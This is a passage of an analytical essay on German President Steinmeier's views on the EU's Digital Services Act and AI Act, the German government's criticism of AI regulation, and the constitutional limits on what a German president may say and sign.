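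One reason he gave was that good competition for the best ideas and the smartest products arises only where the framework is clear. The other was that, without a debate about ethical standards in as many countries as possible, the world could slide into a race towards the lowest standard.

The first reason is plausible but too strongly worded. Clear rules help companies that would otherwise have to guess what a court will later forbid, and they help honest companies compete against careless ones. But the American AI industry grew fast without a general federal law, so competition evidently does not need one. The reason also supports only clear rules. In 2025, a maker of hiring software had to prepare for duties whose technical standards were missing and whose starting date was about to change, which is close to the opposite of what he described.

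His second reason is better because it explains why countries might fail to protect people even though they all want to. If each country fears that strict rules will drive companies away, each will loosen its own, and all may end up with weaker protection than any of them wanted. Shared standards would prevent this, but a European law would do so only if other countries adopted it or companies applied it abroad. His argument therefore depends on the Brussels effect. The AI Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, one of the two dangers Steinmeier named.

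### Criticism from the German government

By 2026 the federal government was raising the objection about innovation. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger raised it in the Bundestag on 20 March, during a debate on the German law that would implement the AI Act. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, Wildberger (2026) described a founder from Munich whose AI makes production processes up to 20% more efficient. He said her first customer was a company in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and the system was simpler to deploy.

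Wildberger concluded that if Europe regulates away every risk in advance, others will set the standards and Europe will have no chance to build its values into the technology. He expected influence to come from building products, whereas Steinmeier expected it to come from good rules.

The founder's story is weak evidence against the AI Act specifically. The high-risk duties did not yet apply in March 2026, and they often will not cover software that optimises a factory. Data protection, slow procurement or cautious German customers could explain the sale just as well. Few people want regulation to eliminate every risk, and the Act leaves most uses of AI unregulated.

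Wildberger's views were closer to Steinmeier's than that one sentence suggests. He said that well-made EU rules can make Europe a more attractive place to do business, and he called safety "our moat", meaning a defence against competitors. In regulated fields such as health care, administration and industry, he expected trustworthiness to decide who succeeds. This is similar to Steinmeier's idea of a seal of quality, but put in business terms. They differ mainly over whether the existing Act is well made, and the government was then pressing to change it through the omnibus.

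Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, was blunter in September. He said that Europe concentrated too much on regulation and that the AI Act was a very complicated set of rules that had not drawn developers to Europe, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026). Whether developers come is a reasonable test of the idea that European rules will become a selling point, though it would be an odd test of a law meant to protect people from harm. If the rules were a selling point already, some developers should want to be close to them.

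But developers also need capital, computing power and customers, so Jarzombek's observation does not show that the rules keep them away. Europe could repeal the Act and still lack the data centres they need. Jarzombek seems to agree that these matter, since the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* reported that he called on companies to invest more in AI data centres.

### Catching up to have a say

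Steinmeier opened the meeting of Nobel laureates in Lindau on 28 June 2026, twelve days after the European Parliament had approved the postponement. In his speech, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier bei der Eröffnung* (Steinmeier, 2026), he said that people must not lose control of AI and that it must remain a tool that supports human judgement without replacing it. He spoke at some length about deepfakes that destroy a person's reputation, with women and girls as the main victims. He did not mention the AI Act or the omnibus, although the omnibus contained a new ban on explicit deepfakes.

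In 2023 he had called AI mediocre, "at least so far", and described it as another powerful tool for science and the arts. He sounded more urgent in Lindau, where he said that people probably could not yet imagine how fast and how radically it would change their lives.

On 1 November 2026, Steinmeier said that Europe cannot say no to AI and must close the gap with the United States and China to have a say in its regulation, according to dpa-AFX's *Steinmeier* (2026). *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026) reported that he called AI the "technology question of the 21st century" and warned of its possible consequences for democratic societies.

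Steinmeier had already called for catching up in 2024, when he asked for faster use of AI, more ambition in companies and public administration, and better conditions for bringing research to market. He said then that naive rejection would be as unwise as pure imitation. Both times, he wanted democracies to have influence over the rules.

Steinmeier's view of where Europe's influence comes from changed. In 2024 he wanted Europe to set standards worldwide by writing a good framework, and he treated innovation as a separate task. By November 2026 he treated technological strength as a condition of being heard, which brought his view close to Wildberger's. His goal had also shrunk from setting worldwide standards to having a say. dpa-AFX paraphrased him, so his exact wording is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that he thought influence depended on technological strength.

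Whether Steinmeier is right depends on which rules he means. Europe does not need its own AI giants to regulate what companies sell there. The EU fined X without having a comparable social network, and in Bradford's theory the EU's power comes from its customers. But that power depends on companies wanting to stay. If European hospitals and factories come to depend on a foreign model without a substitute, its provider can threaten to leave, and the EU will hesitate to enforce the law. A competitive European model would weaken that threat. Technological strength probably matters even more for rules on how companies elsewhere develop the most powerful systems, because such rules require an agreement with the countries where that development takes place.

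Others in Berlin and Brussels were making the same demand that month, usually with the economy in mind. Chancellor Merz called for more speed in the AI competition, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reported on 2 November. Wildberger repeated that Europe must catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026). At the end of the month, the EU's AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026). The AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems will take effect within that period.

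## What a German president may say and sign

Merz and Wildberger can try to turn their demands into policy, whereas Steinmeier can only argue for his. The Parliamentary Council intended this when it drafted the Basic Law. In the Weimar Republic, voters elected the president directly, and he could dismiss the chancellor and govern by emergency decree. Under Article 54, the Federal Convention now elects the president without a debate, so he has no popular mandate to rival parliament's.

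Article 59 makes him Germany's representative under international law. He concludes treaties in the country's name, but the government negotiates them. Changes to the EU's founding treaties need his signature, unlike EU regulations. Under Article 58, his orders and directions are valid only if the chancellor or the responsible minister countersigns them, with a few exceptions such as the appointment of the chancellor. The president does not answer to parliament, so whoever countersigns takes responsibility there for his decision.

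Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether Article 58 covers speeches. An older school reads "orders and directions" to include every politically important act, even an interview, though the government can consent by not objecting. It argues that a president who publicly contradicts the government can do as much damage as one who issues a wrong order, and that parliament can hold nobody to account for it. The narrower reading, now more common, limits the article to legally binding acts, which speeches are not. Nor can a minister countersign an answer to a question from the audience. In line with this reading, presidents give their speeches without a countersignature, although by custom they keep in touch with the government on foreign policy.

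### The judgment on Gauck and the NPD

The main legal limit on what a president says comes from a case against Steinmeier's predecessor, Joachim Gauck. On 29 August 2013, less than four weeks before a federal election, Gauck spoke with several hundred vocational students in Berlin. When one asked about protests by the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) against a home for asylum seekers, Gauck answered that the country needed citizens who take to the streets and "show the nutcases their limits". The NPD complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) that he had interfered in the campaign and violated its right to compete on equal terms.

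The court dismissed the complaint. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 10 June 2014* (2014) starts from the president's task of holding the political community together. He can do this only if he is free to choose his subjects and the form of his remarks, and to name the people he considers responsible for a danger. He needs no special legal authority to speak, and he does not have to give full reasons. The judgment does not settle the dispute over Article 58, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a minister must approve what he says.

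The president must still respect the parties' right to equal opportunities. But the court intervenes only if he takes sides in a way that "evidently neglects the integrative task of his office", and so acts arbitrarily. Insults that merely exclude people and add nothing to a factual debate would normally breach this limit.

The judges conceded that "nutcases" could be defamatory on its own. In context, they read it as a collective term for people who had learned nothing from the Nazi period. They also noted that Gauck had called for democratic means and rejected even the tearing down of posters. Their reading is generous, since a word can describe a group and insult it at the same time, and it shows how freely the court lets a president speak.

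Ministers have less freedom than the president in what they may say. In *Zur Äußerungsbefugnis von Mitgliedern der Bundesregierung* (December 2014), the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the president's standard does not apply to them. The court had already given the reason in its June judgment, where it said that the president does not compete with the parties and lacks the government's means of influencing public opinion. Eder (2017) favors a stricter rule, deriving from the Basic Law a comprehensive duty of neutrality for both the president and ministers. The court accepts that people expect a president to keep some distance from parties and interest groups, but it does not enforce that expectation.

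### Praise for a law and for a court ruling

The 2014 test protects parties, and an endorsement of the DSA or the AI Act does not name one. It can still affect a party indirectly, because the AfD wants to abolish the DSA. But if praising a law counted as taking sides against everyone who opposes it, a president could not support any contested law, and the judges expressly did not want a politically indifferent president.

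Steinmeier's December 2024 warning about outside influence through X comes closer to the limit, because he gave it as an election campaign was beginning and listeners knew which party Elon Musk had endorsed. But he named no party, and his objection would apply equally if a foreign billionaire promoted the Social Democrats. The warning would very probably pass the test, as would his plain support for either EU law.

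His remark on the Künast case is harder to judge. Renate Künast, a Green member of the Bundestag, went to court in 2019 to obtain the data of Facebook users who had abused her in 22 comments. A Berlin court at first refused for all 22, but later decisions gave her the data for twelve. In a ruling published on 2 February 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court set aside the refusal for the other ten because the lower courts had not properly weighed her personal rights against freedom of expression.

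Five days later, Steinmeier "expressly" welcomed the decision in the same speech in which he welcomed the DSA. He thought it complemented important recent legislation and clarified the standard for judging hatred and attacks online. He said that nobody, including politicians, has to put up with online insults without being able to act.

This is more delicate than praise for a law because courts are supposed to decide without pressure from other branches of the state. The case was also still open. The constitutional judges had sent it back to a Berlin court without ruling that the ten comments were criminal insults, and the Berlin court decided for Künast only that autumn. Künast was also due to vote on Steinmeier's re-election six days after the speech, although his majority was already safe.

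Even so, Steinmeier's remark was probably harmless. The lower court had to follow the constitutional ruling whatever he thought of it, and he praised the standard without saying how the court should apply it to the ten comments. The standard protects politicians of every party, including the AfD. He would have done better to mention that the case was still open.

### The power to refuse a signature

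A president has a stronger influence when a law reaches his desk. Article 82 of the Basic Law requires him to sign laws enacted in accordance with the Basic Law. *Das Prüfungsrecht des Bundespräsidenten in der Praxis* (2020), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the federal parliament's research service, reports that most constitutional lawyers conclude he may check both the procedure and the content, and that the Federal Constitutional Court has since recognised this right of review. He may refuse to sign an unconstitutional law but does not have to if the violation does not seem obvious. President Johannes Rau stated the usual threshold in 2002, saying he could refuse only if convinced that a violation existed beyond doubt.

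The president does not review whether a law is good policy. His staff follow each bill and keep a file on it, but he takes no part in the legislative process. His office examines the final text only after the vote, and if doubts remain, it asks the government for a legal opinion.

The research service counts eight laws that presidents had refused to sign by November 2020. Five refusals concerned the limits of federal power or the rights of the states, and two concerned plans to move air traffic control out of direct state administration. Only one, by Heinrich Lübke in 1960, was based on a fundamental right, the freedom to choose and practise an occupation.

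Presidents have more often signed laws with reservations. In 2010 Horst Köhler signed a law on blocking websites only after a long review, and asked the authorities to apply it strictly within the constitution. Parliament repealed it the next year. In 2017 Steinmeier signed a package on federal finances but wrote to the chancellor and the heads of both chambers that he doubted one of its provisions on motorways. Parliament later amended the Basic Law to remove the problem.

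### The law against right-wing extremism and hate crime

In 2020 Steinmeier had to decide whether to sign a law about online platforms. The law responded to far-right violence, including the murder of Walter Lübcke, a local official in Hesse, in June 2019. It raised the penalties for online threats and insults and extended the special protection of politicians against defamation to local politicians. It also changed the NetzDG to make large social networks report some illegal posts to the Federal Criminal Police Office as well as remove them.

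The Fairness-Stiftung's *Gesetz gegen Rechtsextremismus und Hasskriminalitaet im Internet* (2021) lists the offences, which include incitement to hatred, threats of murder or rape, and images of child abuse. The network would have to send each post along with the IP address and port number last assigned to the user, so that the police could find the author. Insults and defamation were exempt because they are often hard to distinguish from lawful opinion.

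The Bundestag passed the law on 18 June 2020, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, cleared it in July. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on 27 May on police access to subscriber data, the information a provider holds about its customers, such as names, addresses and passwords. But the court did not publish that ruling until 17 July, so the Bundestag had voted without being able to read it.

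The judges had compared access to such data to a double door. One law must allow the provider to hand the data over, another must allow the authority to ask for them, and each must limit the purpose and set a sufficient threshold. The existing rules did not adequately limit the purpose or set a high enough threshold. Bayer (2021) explains in *Germany new law against right wing extremism and hate crime* that the new law contained similar provisions. The constitutional doubt was therefore about what the police could learn about users, not whether the state may oblige platforms to act against illegal posts.

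On 5 October 2020 Steinmeier's office wrote to the government that he was suspending the signing procedure until parliament passed an amending law. The research service lists eight earlier refusals and describes this law as still awaiting signature. It is more accurate than Bayer, who writes that Steinmeier "refused" to sign and calls this the eighth such case since 1949. Article 82 sets no deadline and does not mention suspension, but there were precedents. Theodor Heuss held back a law in 1951 until a companion law was ready, and Gauck waited in 2012 for a court decision on the European fiscal treaty.

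Steinmeier's delay let parliament correct one part of the law, whereas a refusal would have stopped all of it. But it also delayed the undisputed parts, including the protection of local politicians. The Social Democrats in the Bundestag, who had voted for the law, found his decision understandable. In *Gesetz gegen Hasskriminalität* (Fechner, 2020), their legal affairs spokesman asked the ministries to fix the law quickly. He also recalled that his party had proposed a two-step procedure, in which a network would first send only the text of a post and hand over the user's data only if the police considered the post criminal. That would have kept the data of many innocent users away from the police, but the final law did not adopt it.

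The repair took longer than the coalition had hoped. The Bundestag passed it on 28 January 2021, the Bundesrat withheld its consent in February, and the government decided on 24 February to call in the committee that mediates between the two chambers (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Anpassung der Regelungen über die Bestandsdatenauskunft*, 2021). Two Social Democrats, Vogt and Grötsch, accused the Greens and the liberal FDP of using data protection as a cover for electioneering, and complained that the hate-speech law still could not take effect (*Manöver von Grünen und FDP behindert die Bekämpfung von Hasskriminalität*, 2021).

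The law was therefore still unsigned on 1 March 2021, when Steinmeier called for platform rules at the Forum Bellevue. The committee reached a compromise on 24 March, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Vermittlungsausschusses* (2021), and both chambers approved it within two days. Steinmeier signed the original law and the repair law together on 30 March, more than nine months after the first vote.

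Bayer reports that under the repaired rules, authorities could demand passwords only with a judicial order, and only to prosecute serious crimes or avert a concrete danger to important interests such as life. To access data, they now needed facts that justified the suspicion, not just vague "indications" as before.

The delay shows that Steinmeier was prepared to hold up a law whose aim he shared. It was not a bold step, though, since the court had just rejected very similar provisions and the governing parties did not resist. His office, the Bundespräsidialamt, refused a request for its correspondence with the government about the law, arguing that the freedom-of-information act does not cover the president's constitutional acts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he pressed a reluctant government or the two sides agreed on the solution early.

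His review also did not protect the law from legal challenge. The reporting duty was due to start in February 2022, but Google and Meta challenged it. On 1 March 2022 a Cologne court provisionally ruled that Germany could not impose it on them, because EU law leaves the regulation of such companies mainly to the country where they are based. The DSA has since introduced its own duty to report suspected crimes that threaten a person's life or safety. Bayer had criticised the draft duty as vaguer than the German list and more likely to produce excessive reports, because platforms must judge which crimes are "likely".

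### The German laws for the DSA and the AI Act

The same review applies to German laws that implement EU regulations. Steinmeier signed the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, which implements the DSA, on 6 May 2024. It took effect on 14 May, three months after the DSA had begun to apply in full. It made the Bundesnetzagentur the national coordinator and repealed most of the NetzDG, including the reporting duty he had signed into law in 2021.

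Germany was even later with the AI Act. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but the cabinet approved its bill only on 11 February 2026, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2025). The Bundestag debated and voted on the bill on 11 June, as *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) had announced, and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the next morning that it had passed. The Bundesrat cleared it in July, according to the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*.

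The law is dated 22 July 2026 and took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Steinmeier presumably signed it on 22 July, unless he was unavailable and the president of the Bundesrat signed for him.

The law names the responsible authorities, sets out fines and includes measures to promote innovation. Authorities that already supervise particular products keep that task, while the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates them, receives complaints from the public and runs a test environment for new AI systems. Wildberger told the Bundestag in March that the government did not want a new "AI super-authority", and that any further centralisation would have to satisfy constitutional law. He was referring to the division of powers between the federation and the states, the kind of problem that has most often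 led presidents to refuse to sign laws.

These two signatures are almost no evidence of Steinmeier's opinion of the DSA or the AI Act, because he would have had to sign constitutional implementing laws even if he disliked both regulations. A refusal would not have stopped the regulations, but it would have left Germany without properly appointed supervisors and open to legal action by the Commission. His speeches are much better evidence of what he supports.

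### When the government wants looser rules

When Steinmeier welcomed the DSA in February 2022, he was in line with the government. Chancellor Olaf Scholz defended it at re:publica on 9 June, according to Reuters' *Social media firms must take responsibility* (2022). Scholz said that laws like the DSA strengthen markets and would not lead to more self-censorship. He compared them with tenant protection, saying that places with more of it have more flats to rent. The comparison might suggest that rules need not drive suppliers away, but it does not address the concern about self-censorship.

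Steinmeier's praise for the AI Act in July 2024 also matched government policy, because Scholz's coalition had accepted the Act by then. By 2026 the government wanted looser rules.

This did not change the law on what Steinmeier may say, because the 2014 test concerns fairness to parties, not agreement with the cabinet. But it made the subject more politically delicate, to a degree that depends on what he says. He can still easily support the AI Act in general terms without contradicting a government that wants to amend the Act, not repeal it. If he had demanded in spring 2026 that the high-risk duties start on time, he would have opposed the government's position during a negotiation. Other member states would have heard conflicting positions from Germany, one from Wildberger, who answers to the Bundestag, and one from a president who does not. On the older reading of Article 58, he would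 have needed the government's consent for such a speech.

There is also a good argument for Steinmeier speaking out about the delay. A president who supports rules only while the government does adds little to the debate, and people need an advocate most when those in power want to postpone a rule that protects them. The constitutional judges wanted the president to be able to point out undesirable developments, and they did not exempt those the government causes. Steinmeier could have explained how the delay would harm job applicants and borrowers, and left the decision to the responsible ministers and parliaments.

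Steinmeier did not mention the Act in Lindau that June, perhaps out of restraint towards the government, or perhaps because he thought a meeting of Nobel laureates was the wrong place for a dispute about deadlines.
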